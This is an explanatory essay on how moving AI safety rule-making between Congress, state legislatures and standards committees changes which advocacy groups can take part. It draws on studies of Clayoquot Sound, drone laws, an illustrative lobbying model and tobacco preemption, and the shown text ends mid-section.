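# Venue shifting and advocacy capacity in the politics of AI safety regulation

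## How the choice of who decides affects who is heard

Venue shifting is the movement of a political decision from one body to another, such as from a city council to a state legislature, or from a legislature to a committee of engineers. Political scientists study it because it often changes who takes part, and therefore the content of the rule. National legislatures, states and private standards committees all now write rules for artificial intelligence. Groups that want protection from AI harms have very unequal advocacy capacity in these venues, meaning the money, staff, expertise and access they need to take part effectively.

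A rule might require AI developers to report serious incidents, such as a model helping someone break into a hospital's network or a chatbot encouraging a teenager to self-harm. Somebody has to decide what counts as serious, how soon the report is due, who receives it and whether the public may read it.

If Congress wrote the rule, committee members and their staff would draft the text, and they would hear mostly from people who work in Washington: federal agencies, lobbyists for the largest AI companies, national trade associations, and those advocacy groups that can pay for an office there. Witnesses at congressional hearings normally come by invitation. In a state legislature, the sponsor has a smaller staff and often a session of only a few months, but many states let anyone who signs up speak at a hearing. The teenager's parents could drive there and testify, and so could a nurses' union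 from the hospital. The companies would usually send lobbyists hired in that state, and they might be doing the same in thirty other capitals that spring. The members of a standards committee are mostly engineers and consultants whose employers pay for their time and travel, and they settle the wording clause by clause, sometimes over years. The parents would have little to say about a draft severity scale, and they would probably never learn that it existed.

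### The terms

A venue is a body with authority to make or change a rule. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones defined venues in 1993 as "the institutional locations where authoritative decisions are made concerning a given issue". *The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework* (Ley and Weber, 2015) adopts their wording. Courts and regulatory agencies are venues under this definition, but a newspaper or a large customer is not, however much influence it has.

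Venue shopping means choosing the venue where one expects the best result. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle 2003) treats it as a key part of any political strategy. Venue shifting is the wider term because it also covers decisions that a law reassigns without any advocate having sought a friendlier venue. A parents' group is venue shopping when it takes its incident-reporting bill to Sacramento after Congress ignores it. A federal statute that removes the subject from the states shifts the venue for everyone, including groups that were content with the state venue.

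A government can pass rule-making down to states or localities, which is called devolution, or hand it to a private body, which is called delegation. In delegating, a legislature could require reports of serious incidents and let a standards committee define "serious." The European Union has left much of the technical detail of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, to such a committee.

Preemption works in the opposite direction, with a higher government's law overriding lower ones. It can set a floor, which allows stricter local rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. If a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could still demand a report within 24 hours under a floor, but its 24-hour rule would be void under a ceiling. Lisa Miller, a political scientist at Rutgers University, notes that most national preemption in the United States sets floors. Her main example of a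 ceiling is gun regulation, which many American cities attempted in the 1990s with majority support. According to Miller's *Federalism is unlikely to save progressive politics*, gun-advocacy groups then persuaded state legislatures to bar cities from going further than state law. The cities sued gun manufacturers instead, and Congress passed a law shielding the manufacturers from liability suits. A residents' group that had won over its own city council would have had to continue its campaign in the state legislature, the courts and Congress.

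*Environmental Federalism as Forum Shopping*, a study of American environmental law, finds that practical advantage has driven the debate over state versus federal regulation far more than principle has. Even so, people on both sides of such disputes tend to argue from constitutional principle.

Spillover means that one jurisdiction's rule changes conduct elsewhere, usually because firms find it easier to apply the rule everywhere. If a developer builds a reporting system to satisfy California and runs it for all its users, people in Texas gain some protection even though nobody lobbied the Texas legislature.

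### Widening a conflict

E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic account of why it matters who decides in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). A political dispute usually begins among a few people while many more look on. The onlookers seldom divide in the same proportions as the original parties, so the balance of forces changes each time some of them join in. The losing side therefore has a reason to bring in outsiders, for example by moving the decision to a larger government, and the winning side has a reason to keep the dispute private. Miller (2007), in *The Representational Biases of Federalism*, reports that most later scholars took this to imply that local conflicts tend to restrict who takes part, and that nationalising them can admit groups that had no voice before. Civil rights in the American South is the obvious example, since state and local governments there enforced the exclusion.

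Baumgartner and Jones turned this into an account of policy change over time. In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, they argue that a settled policy depends on a venue that a small circle of officials and interested firms controls, and on a public image that makes outside interference look unnecessary. In the 1950s, for example, a single federal commission and a single congressional committee dealt with civilian nuclear power, and most coverage presented it as cheap energy and scientific progress. Critics later recast it as a question of safety, which gave courts, state regulators and other congressional committees a reason to claim authority over part of it. Their hearings and rulings produced more criticism, which drew in further venues. The old circle lost control quite quickly after a long period of little change.

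A policy's image and its venue influence each other. Incident reporting suits a standards committee when it is presented as quality control, but suits legislators who face voters when it is presented as child protection. Following the image to a new venue is risky, though, because, as Ley and Weber point out in discussing the theory, the new venue may not favour the group that moves there.

### The campaign for Clayoquot Sound

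Pralle developed her account of venue shopping by studying Canadian forest advocates who took their cause abroad. Their best-known campaign concerned Clayoquot Sound, a stretch of inlets and old-growth rainforest on the west coast of Vancouver Island. The provincial government of British Columbia decided who could log there, and the forestry company MacMillan Bloedel had held licences in the area since 1955 (Killoran Mann 2013, *'Clearcut' Conflict*). Environmental groups had historically had no part in such decisions (Stefanick 2001, *Baby Stumpy and the War in the Woods*). In the late 1980s a task force brought them together with government, industry and labour to seek a plan by consensus. The task force collapsed in 1989 over logging that would continue during the talks and over who should take part, according to the case study *Clayoquot Land Use Decision*. A decision to clearcut two-thirds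 of the old-growth forest followed in 1993.

That summer police arrested more than 800 people for blockading a logging road. Campaigners then took the stump of a 390-year-old red cedar around Canada and Europe, and boycotts of the province's forest products followed. Pralle (2006), in *Branching Out, Digging In*, records protests in five other countries, including Japan and Germany, and finds that the province then changed its forest policy more than it had in decades. She compares this with a dispute from the same years in the Sierra Nevada of northern California, which involved four times as many acres but drew little notice outside the region. Environmentalists and timber interests there negotiated a compromise among local stakeholders, but it later broke down and the dispute ended up in court. Because the two cases also differ in country, law and tactics, they cannot isolate the effect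 of widening a conflict, but the contrast is what Schattschneider would have predicted.

The buyers and demonstrators abroad were not a venue by the definition above. The province kept authority over the forest throughout, but the number and kind of people whose reaction it had to consider changed. Even that may overstate the boycotts' role. Judge-Lord, Scher and Cashore, in *Non-domestic sources of the Canadian boreal forest policy*, studied a later campaign for Canada's northern boreal forest and found that important changes in local and national policy came before the boycotts. They concluded that foreign pressure affected the pace and scale of reform more than its direction, and that much of the lasting influence came from direct work inside Canadian policy-making. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American foundation, had organised that work over many years, at a cost few groups could have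 met.

Opponents can also widen a conflict. Stefanick reports that forestry workers had taken up the environmentalists' methods by 1997 and kept two Greenpeace ships from leaving Vancouver harbour for a week.

Pralle argues that venue choice is often less deliberate than it may appear in the Clayoquot campaign, where groups went abroad after the province would not listen. Groups experiment. They also pick venues that suit their organisational needs and identity, so an organisation built around protest may stay out of a committee room where it could have won something. And they change venues when their understanding of the problem changes. A group that decides logging is a problem of world trade will look to foreign markets for reasons beyond short-term advantage.

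Ley and Weber give more weight to calculation. They interviewed 35 people about the burning of grass-seed fields in Idaho and Washington State, where smoke drifted into nearby cities. The Idaho clean-air group had about 400 members in 2002 and little influence in a state legislature dominated by the distant Boise area. Its opponents were about fifty farming operations that funded their association through a fee on each acre burned. The group went to the federal courts. The Washington advocates first tried collaborating with the growers, then turned to local and state authorities. Both campaigns eventually won tighter limits on burning. Ley and Weber conclude that new groups weigh their own resources, their opponents' resources and the openness of each venue, then learn from failure and change venues. Because both groups survived and won, the study cannot show how often new groups run out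 of money before they can learn from failure.

Legal expertise matters most in court, while political resources such as mobilised voters or friendly legislators matter most in a legislature. Scientific and technical evidence is an advantage before an agency. A group with the same staff can therefore be strong in one venue and nearly helpless in another.

### Whose safety

"Safety interests" here means groups that seek protection from AI harms, and they want different things. Catastrophic-risk groups worry about models that could help someone build a weapon or that could escape human control. They tend to have technical staff and few members. Child-safety groups can bring identifiable victims and their families before legislators. Consumer groups deal with fraud and defective products. Labour unions care about jobs and workplace surveillance, and have members and local branches in many states.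 Civil-rights groups focus on discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and policing, and some have long experience in court.

Advocacy groups would want incident reporting rules to define an "incident" differently. A catastrophic-risk group would want reports of near misses inside a laboratory, before the public was affected. A child-safety group would want reports of harmful conversations. A civil-rights group might find the idea of an "incident" too narrow, because discrimination often shows up only as a pattern across thousands of decisions. A change of venue can strengthen one of these groups while weakening another, and a bargain that satisfies one may give the others nothing.

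Companies also disagree with one another. A developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, has different concerns from a small firm that builds a product on one. A company that already reports incidents voluntarily may welcome a rule that requires its rivals to do the same, and another may accept a federal rule mainly because it would replace several state ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed California's frontier safety bill in 2025 while industry associations opposed it. The number of company lobbyists in a venue is therefore a poor measure of opposition to safety rules.

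### Two expectations about many venues

One tradition holds that more venues give weak groups more chances. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's 1991 Supreme Court opinion in *Gregory v. Ashcroft* credited the federal system with giving citizens more opportunity to take part. After the 2016 election, the legal scholars Heather Gerken and Joshua Revesz argued that dissenters and racial minorities often lead state and local governments and can use them to resist Washington and shape national policy. There is some evidence that groups behave as this view assumes. *Shopping in the political arena*, a survey of charter school advocates in three states, describes how groups that make no progress with a state may turn to local lawmakers, though it finds that resources limit how many venues a group can target.

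Miller expects the reverse in a draft essay, *What's the Matter with American Politics?* She starts from the difficulty of organising large numbers of people for a benefit that everyone will enjoy whether or not they helped. She argues that having many venues makes this harder, because the group must divide its effort and a win in one place may do nothing for members in another. More venues also give a small, well-organised opponent more chances to block a reform. In her figures from lobbying registrations in the American states, 32 organisations were registered in at least 39 states. Of these, 23 were business interests, six were professional associations, and the other three were the AFL-CIO union federation, the American Farm Bureau Federation and the Sierra Club. Citizen groups made up fewer than one in twenty of all lobbies active in more than one state.

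Those registrations predate today's AI groups, and they show which groups were present, not how much influence they had. Miller also reports evidence that complicates her case. Citizen groups are common in local politics, and in one study of Massachusetts they made up more than half of the active groups in three suburban towns. She also grants that campaigners for same-sex marriage and medical marijuana gained by choosing favourable states. Ordinary people can find it easy to enter a single local venue even though they lack the resources to work in all of them.

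Much then depends on how many times each side has to win. If one state's rules spill over into others, a small group needs only one favourable venue, while companies must monitor all fifty states. Without spillover, the group has to win in state after state, which favours organisations already present everywhere. If a higher government can limit how strict state rules are, the group's opponents may need to win only once, in the venue where the group is weakest.

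## What it costs to lobby in many places at once

A group that starts lobbying in a new venue has to spend money before it has persuaded anyone. In a state capital, it needs someone who knows which committee will take the bill and when the deadlines fall, and that person may spend weeks getting to know legislators and their staff. Little of this knowledge and few of these relationships are useful in the next capital. Companies and safety groups both face these costs, but companies usually find it easier to raise the money.

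### Why small groups organise more easily

The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people with a common interest won't necessarily act together to further it, even when all of them would gain. Political scientists had often assumed that they would. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who contributed nothing, and in a large group one person's contribution almost never decides the outcome. A self-interested member therefore does better by letting others contribute. Because every member is in the same position, the campaign may never start, even if they all agree on what they want.

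Suppose an incident-reporting rule would cost each of five AI developers $4 million a year and would be worth $5 a year to each of ten million users. The users would gain $50 million a year, more than twice the developers' combined loss. A campaign for or against the rule costs $1 million. Any one developer could fund the whole campaign against it and expect to gain if its chance of success were above one in four. A user who contributed $5 would give up a year's benefit, and the contribution would almost certainly not change the outcome.

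Each member's incentive to act for the group shrinks as the group grows. Olson's *collective action* (2008), an economics dictionary entry, compares a group of ten identical members, where anyone who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit, with a group of a million, where the share is a millionth. Two large firms, unlike a million people, can also bargain with each other, because each notices what the other does.

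Small groups also tend to put in less effort than would be best for the group, and the largest member usually contributes more than its share while smaller members free ride. In an industry with one or two giant firms, their contributions can still be enough to get a trade association going.

Nearly all large groups that last have found a private reward for people who contribute or a penalty for those who don't, which Olson called a selective incentive. Unions have often made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations deducted dues from farmers' cooperative rebates, and professional associations offer journals, insurance and referrals. Consumers and the unemployed have nothing comparable. Olson observed that there is no major country where most consumers belong to an organisation that works mainly for them.

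Olson was writing about organisations with economic aims, and thought his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic or religious ones. Many safety groups are closer to the philanthropic kind. A foundation that pays a group's salaries removes the need to collect dues from millions of people, as Pew's money did for the campaign in Canada's boreal forest. But the group then depends on a few donors' priorities and may have no members in a legislator's district. Labour unions have both dues and members, so among safety interests they best fit Olson's account of a successful large group.

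### How groups spread their effort

Most American nonprofits do not lobby. Only 31% had engaged in advocacy or lobbying, a significant drop from 2000, according to a 2023 survey reported in Independent Sector's *The Pursuit of Influence* (2024). The survey was the first nationally representative one on the subject in over twenty years. An earlier report from Independent Sector, a membership body for nonprofits and foundations, the *PENS Advocacy Report* (2023), found that larger organisations, those with dedicated policy staff and those working at the state level were more likely to take part.

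*Shopping in the political arena*, a survey of charter-school advocates by Thomas Holyoke, Heath Brown and Jeffrey Henig, examined how committed advocates choose among the venues they can afford to lobby. They preferred lawmakers who shared their views, but most were also drawn to any venue that was already working on the issue. A group with little money may therefore choose its venue according to where the issue is already on the legislative calendar. The advocates also approached the bodies that carry out policy when friendly elected officials could pressure those bodies.

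Experience in one state is only partly useful in another. *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (Stuit, Graves and Shaw, 2016) concluded that efforts to influence political outcomes are local, because the right approach depends, for example, on whether the governor is the dominant political force in the state. It also found that participants judged influence by results, crediting a bill's opponents with much more influence in states where the bill failed than where it passed. The same tendency may affect other studies that ask participants who mattered.

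Some evidence suggests that capacity is not always decisive. Buffardi, Pekkanen and Smith (2015), in *Shopping or Specialization?*, studied nonprofits that took part in policy-making, most of which did not describe themselves as advocacy groups. These organisations moved between the executive and legislative branches, and between elected officials and bureaucrats, but tended to stay at one level of government. The area an organisation served and the source of its revenue predicted which venues it targeted, but its age, structure and capacity did not. A clinic that depends on county contracts, for example, has good reason to talk to the county whatever its size. Capacity may limit how many venues a group can enter, while funding and territory matter more in determining which ones it picks.

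The largest data set comes from the forms American lobbyists must file with the federal government. Gause and Lorenz (2024), in *Lobbying venue selection under separation of powers and resource constraints*, analysed about 1.1 million observations from filings between 2008 and 2016. Each observation covered one organisation's lobbying for one client on one broad issue in one quarter. Lobbyists approached Congress in 76% of observations and the executive branch in 40%, but both in only 16%. Gause and Lorenz measured resources by the number of lobbyists assigned to the issue. An increase of two standard deviations in the logarithm of that number was associated with a rise of more than 30 percentage points in the probability of lobbying both branches.

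Some of that association may run the other way, since an organisation that decides to lobby both branches will assign more people to the job. Gause and Lorenz also report that organisations treat Congress and the agencies as almost perfect substitutes. This result comes partly from how they chose the sample. They dropped filings that named no venue, so any remaining organisation that skipped Congress had to be lobbying the executive.

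Gause and Lorenz's findings on public attention are less expected. When more Americans named an issue area as the country's most important problem, organisations with the fewest lobbyists became about 4 points less likely to lobby Congress alone and nearly 4 points more likely to lobby only the executive. Those with the most lobbyists turned towards Congress. Gause and Lorenz suggest that legislators become harder to persuade in private once an issue is prominent, and that poorer groups may do better with protest or publicity. The forms do not record protest, publicity or work in the courts, and they generally omit clients that spend less than a quarterly threshold ($14,000 in 2023). The smallest safety groups would often fall below it.

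A rich organisation can take part in more disputes than a poor one, and so win more of them, even if its odds in any single dispute are no better. Congress and the federal agencies are in the same city, so if most organisations can't afford to lobby both, lobbying in a second state is likely to be harder still.

### When the decision moves

*Lobbying Across Venues* (Jourdain, Hug and Varone, 2017) traces four policy disputes in California through the legislature, the executive branch, the courts and ballot initiatives. When a dispute moved to a new venue, groups that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to return than groups that had succeeded. Public interest groups were also more likely than business groups to work in several venues and to come back to the same one. The paper concludes that having several venues offsets any advantage one type of group may have in a single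 venue.

The method's advantage over surveys is that it records what groups did. Varone, Gava and colleagues (2018), in *Interest groups as multi-venue players*, used it to compare disputes over stem-cell research, railways and renewable energy in California and Switzerland. They searched agency files, lobbying reports, court records and campaign contributions, and found 593 groups in the California disputes. About 20% of these worked in more than one venue and only 1% in more than two. Across both places, 32% of citizen groups, a category that includes unions and churches, worked in more than one venue, compared with 29% of business groups. This small gap remained after they allowed for the issue, the political system and earlier defeats.

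The renewable-energy dispute in California produced about thirty binding decisions over more than a decade. Pacific Gas and Electric, a large utility, lobbied on all four main laws and on most of the state utility regulator's decisions. It also gave $13.9 million to defeat a 2008 ballot measure that would have raised the state's renewable-energy targets. The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, opposed the utilities in the legislature, the governor's office and the regulator, where it supplied detailed analysis. Few groups did as much, and most unions took part only in the legislature.

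Citizen groups sometimes enter a venue to show their members that they are still fighting, rather than to win there. In Switzerland, the Basel Appeal, a group critical of genetic engineering, forced a referendum on the stem-cell law to attract members and money, although its leaders thought they could not win. A group's appearance in several venues is therefore poor evidence of its influence. Connections do not guarantee success either. Varone, Ingold and Jourdain, in *Defending the status quo across venues and coalitions*, found that a central place in the network of allies was not enough to improve the results of groups defending existing stem-cell policy in California.

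Because the California venues all belong to one state, a group that has followed a bill through the legislature already knows the issue, the officials and its opponents when the agency begins to write regulations, and it can often send the same people. This fits the finding that nonprofits move between branches but stay at one level of government. It is much weaker evidence that citizen groups could follow an issue through fifty states.

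Industries also change venues after a defeat. *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries' Venue Shifting* (Yue and Wang, 2023) examines how American drone companies responded when towns and counties banned flights over places such as parks, schools and private property. It identifies 797 local bans in 27 states. Fighting each ban separately would have taken hundreds of campaigns, but a state legislature can usually take the power to regulate away from its cities. By 2019, sixteen states had done so in whole or in part. Utah's 2017 law barred local governments from regulating private drone use at all, while Florida's, from the same year, let them keep ordinances on matters such as voyeurism, harassment and property damage.

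Yue and Wang counted the lobbyists that four drone trade associations hired in each state from 2013 to 2019. The associations hired more lobbyists in states with more local bans, and states where they had more lobbyists were more likely to overrule their localities the following year. The associations responded most strongly in states that voted more Republican overall than the places with bans. In those states, an increase from zero to five local bans was associated with about 0.3 more lobbyists, while in states without such a political gap the number barely changed. The associations too were careful about where they spent money, lobbying in only 14 states over the whole period.

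Strong local feeling about drones could have caused both the bans and the lobbying. Yue and Wang controlled for protests, the size of the drone industry and lasting differences between states. They also reweighted the data by the share of very windy days, because wind makes drones crash and crashes lead to bans. West Hollywood banned drones in 2016 after one hit a power line on a windy day and cut off electricity to hundreds of homes. Reweighting by wind cannot remove the effect of a political change inside a state, so it remains uncertain whether the bans caused the lobbying. The order of events is consistent with that explanation, since local bans came first, followed by lobbyists in the state capital and then a state law.

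Olson's theory helps explain how such a young industry could manage this. Most drone companies were small, but large firms such as Google and Amazon were also entering the business. Yue and Wang note that such firms are usually willing to pay for a campaign that benefits the whole industry.

### Legislatures with few staff

A legislature's resources matter as well. New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year, and in many other states members serve part-time and have little or no policy staff. A member who wants to introduce a bill on AI incident reporting would have to find out what other states require, write definitions that a court could apply and answer objections from companies. An outside organisation can supply a finished draft, talking points and expert witnesses.

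In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared state legislation with model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of companies and mostly conservative state legislators. Legislators who lacked the time and resources to develop policy on their own were more likely to use ALEC's text. Ideology mattered too, since the bills appealed mainly to conservatives, but agreeing with a proposal does not by itself explain copying its wording.

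A template bill, a draft law that its backers promote in many legislatures with few changes, spreads the cost of drafting over all of them. Any organisation that can write a good bill can use this method, which has been important in state privacy law. A small safety group could use it to reach a legislator it could never afford to visit. But after introduction, opponents ask for amendments and the sponsor needs advice the same day, so a group with nobody in the capital may lose control of its text. Hertel-Fernandez's *State Capture* (2019) describes how liberals repeatedly tried to build a counterpart to ALEC but struggled to secure lasting support for it.

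### Whether the richer side wins

More lobbyists in more places do not guarantee better results. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues tested the link between money and outcomes. They took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue for four years. A side's resources explained little about whether it got what it wanted. Rich and poor organisations often worked on the same side, so the opposing coalitions were more evenly matched than a comparison of individual groups would suggest. Gause and Lorenz's review of later research also describes lobbying resources as an inconsistent and indirect source of influence.

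Baumgartner and his colleagues found that existing policy was hard to change, and most of the proposals they followed failed. This favours anyone content with current law, whatever their budget. A safety group that wants a reporting rule where none exists is at a disadvantage, but the same resistance to change would help it defend the rule once it had passed. Existing policy may also reflect money that interest groups spent long before a study begins, and a sample of issues with active lobbyists leaves out those that nobody could afford to raise.

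Business influence appears stronger in the less visible work of federal agencies. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared almost 1,700 public comments with the draft and final versions of more than 30 agency rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters asked for, but did not appear to do the same for other commenters. Business had more influence on rules where it supplied a larger share of the comments. This may be because business comments contain better technical information, which agencies would have good reason to use, but that would still favour organisations that can pay experts to produce it.

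These results are easier to reconcile if money matters most in determining who takes part. In the Washington disputes that Baumgartner and his colleagues studied, each side could often find an ally with money, but an agency rule may attract detailed comments from only one side. Varone and colleagues found a similar imbalance in California and Switzerland, where 61% of the business groups in the disputes they studied took part in the executive venue, compared with 29% of the citizen groups. In the legislatures, 69% of the citizen groups took part, compared with 58% of the business groups.

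### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers can show how the number of venues affects a small group's chances. Safety groups have a budget of 10 and industry has 100. Each side pays 1 to enter a venue and can spend the rest on lobbying. A side's chance of winning a venue is its share of the spending there, so if safety groups spend *s* and industry spends *i*, the safety groups' chance is *s* / (*s* + *i*). The outcome in one venue does not affect any other.

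With a single venue, both sides pay to enter and spend the rest of their budgets on lobbying. That leaves 9 for safety groups and 99 for industry, so the safety groups win with probability 9/108, or 8.3%.

With ten venues, industry pays 10 to enter them all and spends 9 in each. Safety groups cannot do this, because the entry costs alone would use up their budget. If they enter two and spend 4 in each, their chance of winning in each is 4/13, or 31%. They lose both with probability (9/13)², or 48%, which leaves a 52% chance of at least one win. If they need only one win, two venues is the best choice, since entering one would give them a 50% chance, three just under 50%, and five only 41%.

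Safety groups are absent from the other eight venues and win none of them, so their average chance across all ten is 6.2%, lower than the 8.3% they had with a single venue. If the ten states had equal populations, the average resident would be less likely to get the protection than under a single national decision, even though the chance that at least one state adopts it has risen from 8.3% to 52%.

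Industry does better if it can see where the safety groups have gone. If it enters only those two venues and spends 49 in each, the safety groups' chance of winning falls to 4/53 in each, and their chance of at least one win falls to about 15%. The drone associations did something similar when they hired more lobbyists in states where local bans had appeared.

| Arrangement | Safety groups' chance in each venue they enter | Chance of at least one win | Average chance over all venues |
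|---|---|---|---|
| One venue | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Ten venues, industry in all ten | 31% | 52% | 6.2% |
| Ten venues, industry only in the safety groups' two | 7.5% | 15% | 1.5% |

If a safety rule works only when all ten venues adopt it, the safety groups have no chance of success. Removing the entry costs would hardly help. Each side could then spread its whole budget over the ten venues, and safety groups would have a 1 in 11 chance of winning each. They would have a 61% chance of winning at least one, but only about a one in 26 billion chance of winning all ten.

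How devolution affects safety groups depends on whether one strict venue is enough. If one state's rule spills over into the others, the groups are better off with ten venues than one, even if industry follows them. If each state's rule protects only its own residents, they do slightly better with a single venue. If developers can avoid the rule by moving to a state that has not adopted it, the groups need a single venue.

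The safety groups' chances fall if a higher government can override the states. Suppose a state win must survive a second contest in one national venue, where both sides have fresh budgets and the safety groups again have an 8.3% chance. Their overall chance is then 52% of 8.3%, or about 4%, which is worse than if they had started in the national venue. The drone companies used this kind of second contest against cities by going to the state.

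The ten-to-one ratio is arbitrary, and actual AI lobbying budgets differ from one capital to another. More importantly, only spending affects a venue's decision in the model, while in practice public opinion can also matter a great deal. By 2020 more than 90% of American states had passed laws that nullified local rules on ridesharing, but only 13% of the states with fracking had done the same for local rules on fracking. Yue and Wang attribute much of the difference to ridesharing's popularity with passengers, drivers and the wider public. A popular safety rule might likewise survive a large campaign against it.

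Officials who already agree with a group can also do much of its work for free. A committee chair who wants a bill the group suggested can schedule the hearing, call witnesses and trade votes. The charter-school advocates and the federal lobbyists both tended to choose venues where they had such allies. In the model, a unit of safety spending would then achieve more in some venues than in others, so ten venues would give the groups a better chance of finding a favourable one.

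The model also assumes that nobody learns from one contest to the next. But a group that loses in one state may bring a better bill to another, and the California groups that returned after a defeat had at least seen their opponents' arguments. Industries also learn. The drone associations responded more strongly to local bans in states that had already overruled local limits on e-cigarettes or the sharing economy. They also appeared to respond more when their own members had seen drone laws succeed elsewhere, but that effect disappeared when Yue and Wang considered all the sources of information together.

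## Tobacco: local smoking bans and state laws that overrode them

American cigarette companies had far more money than their opponents in the 1970s and 1980s, yet they lost many disputes over smoking in public places to residents who turned up at city council meetings. Berkeley, California, adopted one of the first local restrictions in 1977. California voters rejected statewide measures in 1978 and 1980 after tobacco companies paid for large campaigns against them. Campaigners then went back to the cities, and in 1983 San Francisco passed an ordinance restricting smoking at work. The industry forced a referendum on it, but the city's voters narrowly kept it.

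Early ordinances often required only a nonsmoking section. They became easier to defend as medical evidence accumulated. A National Cancer Institute monograph counts 13 studies of secondhand smoke and lung cancer by 1986, when reports from the Surgeon General and the National Research Council ended any genuine scientific controversy over whether secondhand smoke could cause disease. *Preemption in tobacco control* (Siegel et al., 1997) reports that about 1,006 communities had a local tobacco ordinance of some kind by the end of 1995.

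### Why the industry lost in city councils

The industry's own staff said there were too many local governments for them to cover. In 1990 Walker Merryman of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, pointed out that the country had 95,000 local units of government and that the industry's resources were finite. A year later he told a newspaper, "We can't be everywhere at once." In a 1994 internal document, Tina Walls of Philip Morris compared the campaigners to Pac-Man because they gobbled up one community at a time. She thought the approach made sense for them because a small group could have more effect in a town than in a larger jurisdiction.

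These remarks appear in *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (2005), a collection of short extracts from company documents and the press compiled by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights. The group campaigned for the local ordinances and chose the extracts to support its case. But the speakers worked for several companies and made similar points over about a decade, sometimes in documents meant only for colleagues. Raymond Pritchard of the cigarette maker Brown and Williamson said in 1986 that the industry had a reasonably good record against state smoking restrictions but a less encouraging one against local restrictions.

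Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, gave the bluntest account when he said of the industry in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995, "We could never win at the local level." Its first priority was therefore to move the subject to the federal government or, failing that, to the states. Crawford served in the Maryland legislature from 1966 to 1983 and lobbied for the Tobacco Institute from 1986 to 1991, according to LittleSis' *Victor L Crawford*, a profile in a database of political connections. He developed throat cancer in 1991 and later began to tell reporters how the industry worked. When asked about his own responsibility, he would say that he had known cigarettes killed people and "I did it for the money", according to American Journalism Review's *Top of the Review*.

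Crawford was dying and wanted to undo some of what he had done, so he had a reason to put things starkly. His "never" is too strong. *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden 2006) reports that only about half of the 663 American cities and towns with more than 50,000 people adopted some form of smoking control in the 25 years to 2000. But his order of preference matches what Walls wrote privately a year earlier, that Philip Morris was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states."

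Tobacco companies also got less influence for their money in cities than in state capitals. Council members lived among the people who testified, and companies could not easily find residents to testify for them. Ron Saldana, who worked for the Tobacco Institute in California, said in the 1980s that he lost all credibility once people knew whom he represented, so he tried to stay behind the scenes. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* (Chakraborty, Berman et al., 2025) suggests that pressure from constituents, relative to lobbying and campaign contributions, may matter more at the local level than at the state level.

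State legislatures suited the tobacco industry better. Shipan and Volden cite Michael Givel and Stanton Glantz (2001) among the researchers who linked legislators' votes on smoking bills to tobacco lobbying and campaign contributions. Givel and Glantz studied the 1990s using industry documents, government records and reports on individual states. They describe how the industry combined lobbying and contributions with media campaigns, front groups and allies in other industries. In Pennsylvania, some health groups employed lobbyists who also represented tobacco companies. Contributions often go to legislators who already agree with the donor, so the link with votes does not show how many votes the money changed.

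### How the industry moved the decision

In 1994, Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris summed up the industry's strategy as "accommodation" and "preemption". Accommodation meant keeping room for smokers, for example with separate sections in restaurants. The industry could support a state law that required such arrangements and present it as a reasonable compromise. Preemption meant including a clause that forbade cities and counties to go further, which made the state's requirements a maximum instead of a minimum.

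Siegel and colleagues found that the industry increasingly amended genuine tobacco control bills so that they overrode local rules. A health group that had spent months on a bill might see the clause appear shortly before a vote. It then had to accept a weak statewide rule that kept its allies in the cities from passing stronger ones, or try to defeat its own bill. Either choice required someone in the capital who noticed the amendment and understood its effect, which a volunteer group in a distant town was unlikely to have.

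The Synar Amendment, a 1992 federal law, required states to prohibit cigarette sales to people under 18 or risk losing federal grants for treating substance abuse. Every state therefore needed a law on the subject, and the industry also used the resulting bills to add preemption. Siegel and colleagues also describe "superpreemption" bills, which would have ended all local control of tobacco policy, including rules on sales and advertising.

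They counted 29 states where the industry had advanced laws overriding some local authority over tobacco. Legislators introduced 26 bills containing preemption in the 1996 sessions, but only two became law. *Preempting Industry Preemption*, a history by the campaign group Corporate Accountability, counts seven state laws preempting local smoke-free rules between 1986 and 1991, ten in the next five years and seven between 1997 and 2008. It attributes the slowdown to health groups' mobilisation. The low success rate in 1996 fits that explanation, although many of the states most open to preemption already had such a law by then.

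The industry also sued local governments, or threatened to, arguing that state law preempted their ordinances or that the ordinances violated the US Constitution. In the cases that Nixon, Mahmoud and Glantz collected in *Tobacco industry litigation to deter local public health ordinances*, the industry usually lost.

Once a preemption law had passed, the companies needed only to defend it. One objective in a 1995 Philip Morris document was to fend off attempts to remove preemption or strengthen statewide restrictions. Some laws left existing ordinances in place but barred councils from strengthening them, as North Carolina's did for local rules in force before 15 October 1993 (American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation, 2019). Residents who had already won a local ordinance would then have to go to the state legislature for a stronger one. Drone companies later overturned local flight bans in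 the same way.

The pattern returned when states began raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. *Adoption of Tobacco 21*, a study of ten states, reports that tobacco companies openly fought the first of these laws. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, decided in 2018 to stop opposing them, and interviewees said that companies had written letters of support and proposed or drafted bills. Of the forty states that passed such a law, seven added or expanded preemption when they did so and none removed it, according to *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US*.

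### Whether local bans led to state laws

Campaigners hoped that if enough cities passed ordinances, the state would eventually act. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden were the first to test this nationwide. They describe one way local laws could make a state legislature more likely to act and another way they could make it less likely.

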